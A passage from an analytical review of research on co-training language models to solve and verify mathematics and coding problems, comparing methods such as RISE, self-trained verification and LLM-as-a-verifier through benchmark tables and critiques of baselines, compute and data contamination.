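| Trained only to verify, MATH500 | 54.6 | 65.6 | 74.7 |
| Trained only to solve, MATH500 | 53.7 | 59.6 | 70.9 |

The prompts and sampling settings probably differed, so a gap of a point or two means little. Still, verification training seems to have left accuracy on these problems roughly unchanged, while solving training may have lowered it at the two larger model sizes. If so, the solving-only runs are a weak baseline, and matching them is less impressive than it sounds.

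The solving-only models may be weak because their solutions are too long. The models could write at most 10,240 tokens, and the largest solving-only model averaged 7,053 tokens on AIME 2024, so many of its solutions probably hit the limit. The paper attributes the shorter solutions of the verification-only models to better checking, which would let a model catch mistakes early and skip pointless rechecks. A simpler possibility is that verification training did not push the models to write more than they already did.

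Two other results from the same paper do include the starting models, and they support real transfer. With majority voting over 32 solutions, the smallest model averaged about 23% on four benchmarks both before training and after solving-only training, and about 25% after verification-only training. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps of 1,545 solutions to contain mistakes, and asked the models to continue from there. The verification-only model recovered much more often than either the starting model or the solving-only one. So verification training seems to teach a model to notice errors in work it is continuing, even if this adds little to its accuracy when it solves a problem from the beginning.

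### Does learning to solve teach verifying?

The paper's claim about the other direction is stronger. It holds that improving a model's solving does not bring a corresponding improvement in verifying. To test this beyond the models' own solutions, the researchers had each model judge solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the percentage judged correctly:

| Parameters | Before training | Trained only to solve | Trained only to verify |
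|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The claim holds for the two smaller models. Solving practice had no effect on one and made the other worse. But it improved the 7-billion-parameter model by 4.4 points, compared with 5.0 for verification training, so solving practice alone gave most of the gain.

One possible reason is that a model can check a solution by solving the problem again and comparing answers. A better solver is then automatically a better verifier, provided it can solve the problem. If this explanation is right, transfer from solving to verifying should grow with model size. But only one model provides evidence for such a trend, and Wu and Raghunathan found only a marginal improvement in self-verification after they trained Qwen3-8B, a slightly larger model, to solve hard mathematics problems.

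The scores are also raw accuracies, and the paper does not state how many of the solutions were correct. The smallest model started at 45.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced set. Some of its 16.7-point gain could come from a change in which verdict it usually gives. Its verdicts on its own solutions suggest that it learned more than that. Before training, adding these verdicts to a majority vote lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, and barely changed it on the other three benchmarks. After verification training, adding them raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH500 and 1.4 on OlympiadBench, and did not lower it on Minerva.

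### Mixing, staging and alternating

If each task teaches something that the other does not, combining them should beat either one. The researchers compared three ways to do so, with the same settings and 1,000 steps in total. One mixes solutions and verdicts in every step, as RISE does. Another spends 400 steps on verifying and then 600 on solving. The last alternates, running several steps of solving and then a phase of verifying that uses the solutions just written. The table gives average solving accuracy over the six benchmarks:

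| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Verifying only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Verifying, then solving | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Alternating between solving and verifying beat solving-only training at every model size, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Mixing the two helped only the smallest model and lowered the largest model's score by 1.7 points. At 3 billion parameters, though, no combination had a higher average score than training on verifying alone.

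The difference between alternating and mixing is surprising, because two small updates taken one after the other change the weights almost exactly as their sum would. It may come from how much each task counts in training. The method averages the training signal over all the tokens in a batch, so in a mixed batch a solution of several thousand tokens outweighs a verdict of a few hundred. In an alternating run, some updates train only on verdicts. Alternation would then work like a larger λ, and a mixed run with more weight on the verdicts might do just as well. The paper does not test this, but it argues that solving dominates training in earlier methods that mix the tasks.

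These runs had equal numbers of steps, but not necessarily equal computation. A verification-only step requires 1,024 solutions and then 1,024 verdicts, while a solving-only step requires only the solutions, but the solutions are much shorter after verification training. Alternating is the fairest comparison because its verifying phases reuse solutions the model has already written. The experiment measured only how well the combined models solve, so it doesn't show that they verify better than a model trained only to verify.

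### Learning from a copy that has the reference solution

Self-trained verification, Wu and Raghunathan's method, trains a model to solve and verify in separate stages. It starts from the premise that a verifier can learn from a right-or-wrong label that a solution is wrong, but not where the mistake is.

In one example, a sequence starts with 1, 2, 3, ..., 2020, and each later term is the average of the previous 2,020 terms. The task is to find the limit, rounded down. Qwen3-8B averaged the first 2,020 terms and answered 1010. The correct answer is 1347, because the larger starting terms stay in the averaging window longer and so affect the limit more. The untrained model approved the incorrect solution when asked to check it.

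A model that can't find such a mistake unaided can often find it with a correct solution at hand, because it only has to compare the two. The training uses this:

1. The generator writes a solution to a problem.
2. The verifier reads the problem and the solution, and writes a criticism and a verdict.
3. A teacher goes over the same criticism and gives its own probabilities for each next token. The teacher is the same model, but its prompt also contains the reference solution.
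4. Training moves the verifier's probabilities towards the teacher's. It also rewards verdicts that match the answer key.

The loss that training minimises is

L(θ) = L_distil(θ) + λ · L_verdict(θ)

where L_distil measures how far the verifier's probabilities are from the teacher's. After training, the verifier works without reference solutions.

The verifier always trains on criticisms that it wrote itself, and this seems to matter. When Wu and Raghunathan trained it to imitate a teacher's criticisms instead, its feedback did not help the generator. They explain that once such a verifier's own writing departs from the teacher's, it has to continue from text unlike what it was trained on. Rewarding only the verifier's verdicts helped only slightly.

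The verifier was tested in a loop in which Qwen3-8B solved a problem, received feedback and revised its solution, for up to 20 rounds. "Hard" problems were ones the model had solved in fewer than a fifth of 32 attempts, and the "hardest" were ones it had never solved. On the hard problems, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On the hardest science questions, the trained verifier raised accuracy from 1.5% to 21.0%, while the untrained one raised it only to 2.1%.

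The feedback is still far from perfect. In another example, the trained verifier correctly rejects a solution but marks the solution's figure of 140 hours as wrong, then calculates the same figure itself.

### Gains beyond the RLVR plateau

Wu and Raghunathan then took a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR and trained it inside the loop with the verifier frozen. They rewarded the generator if the final revised solution was correct.

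Training the generator to use feedback also improved its first attempts, which it writes before receiving any feedback. Accuracy on these attempts rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. Continuing ordinary RLVR for the same number of steps gave no gain.

A likely explanation is that feedback produces a training signal on problems where every unaided attempt fails. With feedback, some revised solutions succeed, so the rewards within a group are no longer all the same. What the model learns from those solutions can then improve its first attempts.

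The next comparison shows how much the trained verifier contributed. It gives accuracy in percent over the hard and hardest problems together:

| Further training after RLVR converged | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| With feedback that the generator wrote itself | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| With the first half of the reference solution in the prompt | 29.1 | 38.5 |
| With feedback from the trained verifier | 31.2 | 43.3 |

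The version with self-written feedback uses only the answer key, with no verifier training or reference solutions. It still produced 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on first attempts, so most of that gain seems to come from practice at revising and only a little from a better verifier. The trained verifier made more difference after 20 rounds, where it added 3.9 points.

This is evidence that checking can help a model learn to solve problems, but not much evidence for training one set of weights to do both. The trained verifier and the generator had separate weights by the time the generator learned from the verifier. In the self-feedback version, one network played both roles, but it received no separate reward for verifying.

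The comparison with longer RLVR is also uneven because each episode in the loop contains several solutions and checks, so it takes more computation than one solution. More steps of ordinary RLVR would probably not have closed the gap, since it had stalled. Sampling many more solutions to each problem might have closed it by occasionally producing a correct one.

### The gains side by side

The table compares how much each method changed first-attempt accuracy relative to training only on solving. The figures are in percentage points.

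| Method | Parameters | Change in solving | Was computation equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL^V | 1.5 and 7 billion | higher with leave-one-out PPO, lower with GRPO and a large λ | nearly, as verdicts are one word |
| RISE | 1.5, 3 and 7 billion | +0.4, +1.0, +1.2 | no, verdicts added an eighth more responses |
| V1-PairRL | 4 billion | +2.7 to +8.7 on code | equal responses per problem |
| Both in every step | 1.5, 3 and 7 billion | +0.9, 0.0, −1.7 | equal steps |
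| Alternating | 1.5, 3 and 7 billion | +2.5, +0.9, +1.4 | equal steps |
| Verifier in the loop | 8 billion | +11.0 on hard problems, +4.0 on the hardest | equal extra steps |

V1-PairRL is the best evidence for the equal-compute claim, at least for solving, because its model solved more problems after half as much training on solving.

Most of the other co-training gains are under 3 points, and most of the papers don't report repeating a training run with different random seeds. A difference of 1 point between two single runs could easily be chance. Most of the results show an improvement, which is some evidence of a real effect, but solving gets worse with some algorithms and schedules, so co-training doesn't reliably improve it as premise 5 suggests. The clearest and most consistent gains are in verifying, which the models had hardly practised before.

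All but one of the rows concern mathematics, and none of the models has more than 8 billion parameters. Nearly all the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, which is a serious limitation.

### Models that improve with random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to correctness. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, random rewards raised accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse when trained the same way, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

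Random rewards should teach a model nothing, because they are as likely to raise a solution's probability as to lower it. Later papers disagree about why they seemed to help:

- The clipping rule in GRPO may favour what the model already tends to write. If the rule removes the gain from raising a token's probability by more than 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can go all the way to 1. For Qwen2.5-Math, this could reinforce a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.
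- The model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues along these lines that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.
- Strong models may benefit whatever their family. Some researchers find gains on models other than Qwen and calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a learning signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes training on random rewards as mainly changing entropy, meaning how varied the model's outputs are, rather than extracting information from the rewards.

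*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

In co-training, verification training could improve solving in the same way, without any transfer of skill. It is also reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and its rewards don't depend on whether the model can solve them. A simple control would be to reward the verdicts at random. If solving improved just as much, learning to verify could not be the reason. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* doesn't report this control.

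The worry applies less when comparing two trained models. A Qwen2.5 model trained only to solve problems should also benefit from memorised answers and useful habits, so these can't easily explain why a model trained to both solve and verify does even better.

AIME 2025 is the only one of the paper's six benchmarks that appeared after Qwen2.5 was released, so the models can't have memorised it. On that benchmark, the solving-only model beat every version with verification training at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. Its lead over the alternating version was 2.5 points at 3 billion and 0.4 at 7 billion. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so this is weak evidence, but still a reason to doubt that the gains on older benchmarks would carry over to new problems.

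V1-PairRL and self-trained verification are less exposed to this problem. V1-PairRL was tested on programming, and for self-trained verification, Wu and Raghunathan chose problems that the starting model rarely or never solved and so is unlikely to have memorised. However, both methods used Qwen3 models, and neither has been repeated on a model from another family. CoVerRL improved both solving and verifying in a Llama model, but it took its labels from majority votes and was not compared with training on an answer key.

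### Do large models need this training?

A large model may already verify well enough without special training. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) get better verdicts from existing models by calculating the score differently. Normally, a model asked for a rating from 1 to 5 outputs its most likely number, so many solutions tie. Their method instead averages all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model gives 60% to a 5 and 40% to a 4, the score is 4.6 instead of 5.

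One test compared two attempts at speeding up a database query, only one of which was correct. In 100 repeated checks, the usual ratings tied 88 times and gave the correct attempt the higher score 12 times. Averaging over the same five ratings gave it the higher score 69 times, and averaging over a 20-point scale did so 77 times. The full method also repeats each check, scores several criteria separately and picks a winner by tournament.

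On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an AI agent carries out on a computer's command line, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.1% of its attempts. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model with no extra training, acted as the verifier and chose one of five attempts per task, accuracy rose to 86.5%, a gain of about three tasks. Perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%.

A result closer to self-verification comes from a revised version of the benchmark, on which DeepSeek V4 Flash chose among five of its own attempts per task and reached 88.0%, or about 78 of the 89 tasks. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quotes this result from the official release of Kwok and colleagues' method. It can't be compared directly with the 86.5%, because the revision, which Terminal-Bench (2026) released in May, fixed problems in 28 tasks.

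The choice also mattered for fewer tasks than the total suggests. All five attempts succeeded on 50 tasks and all five failed on 3, which leaves 36 where a verifier could make a difference:

| Verifier | All 89 tasks | 36 tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues' method, GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
| Kwok and colleagues' method, DeepSeek V4 Flash judging its own attempts | about 78 | about 28 |
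| Sun and colleagues' method, GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| Perfect choice | 86 | 36 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash verified its own attempts better than GPT-5.6 Luna verified the same attempts, so using the same weights to solve and verify was no obvious handicap here. But DeepSeek's scores came from token probabilities, while GPT-5.6 Luna's came from written ratings, 77% of which fell between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

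Sun and colleagues improved on this without training either. Their verifier turns each attempt into a list of claims and requirements, then runs programs and inspects files to check them. Its lead is somewhat uncertain, because a task counted as solved if any of the attempts tied for first place was successful. When they gave an agent the same kind of feedback while it worked, it completed 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63, but took about ten times as long.

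These results show that large models can verify usefully without further training devoted to verification. Such training might still help, since even the best verifier missed 6 of the 36 tasks where the choice mattered. Neither Kwok and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues trained the models to verify, but the developers may already have done so, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeekMath-V2 and Kimi did with K2.

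The benefit of training is clearer for small models. In Wu and Raghunathan's loop, a trained verifier with 1.7 billion parameters helped Qwen3-8B about as much as an untrained one with 8 billion. Final accuracy on hard problems was 21.7% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. It was 26.4% with a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier, 1 point below the result with a trained 8-billion-parameter one. Nobody has yet published the same comparison for a model as large as DeepSeek V4 Flash.
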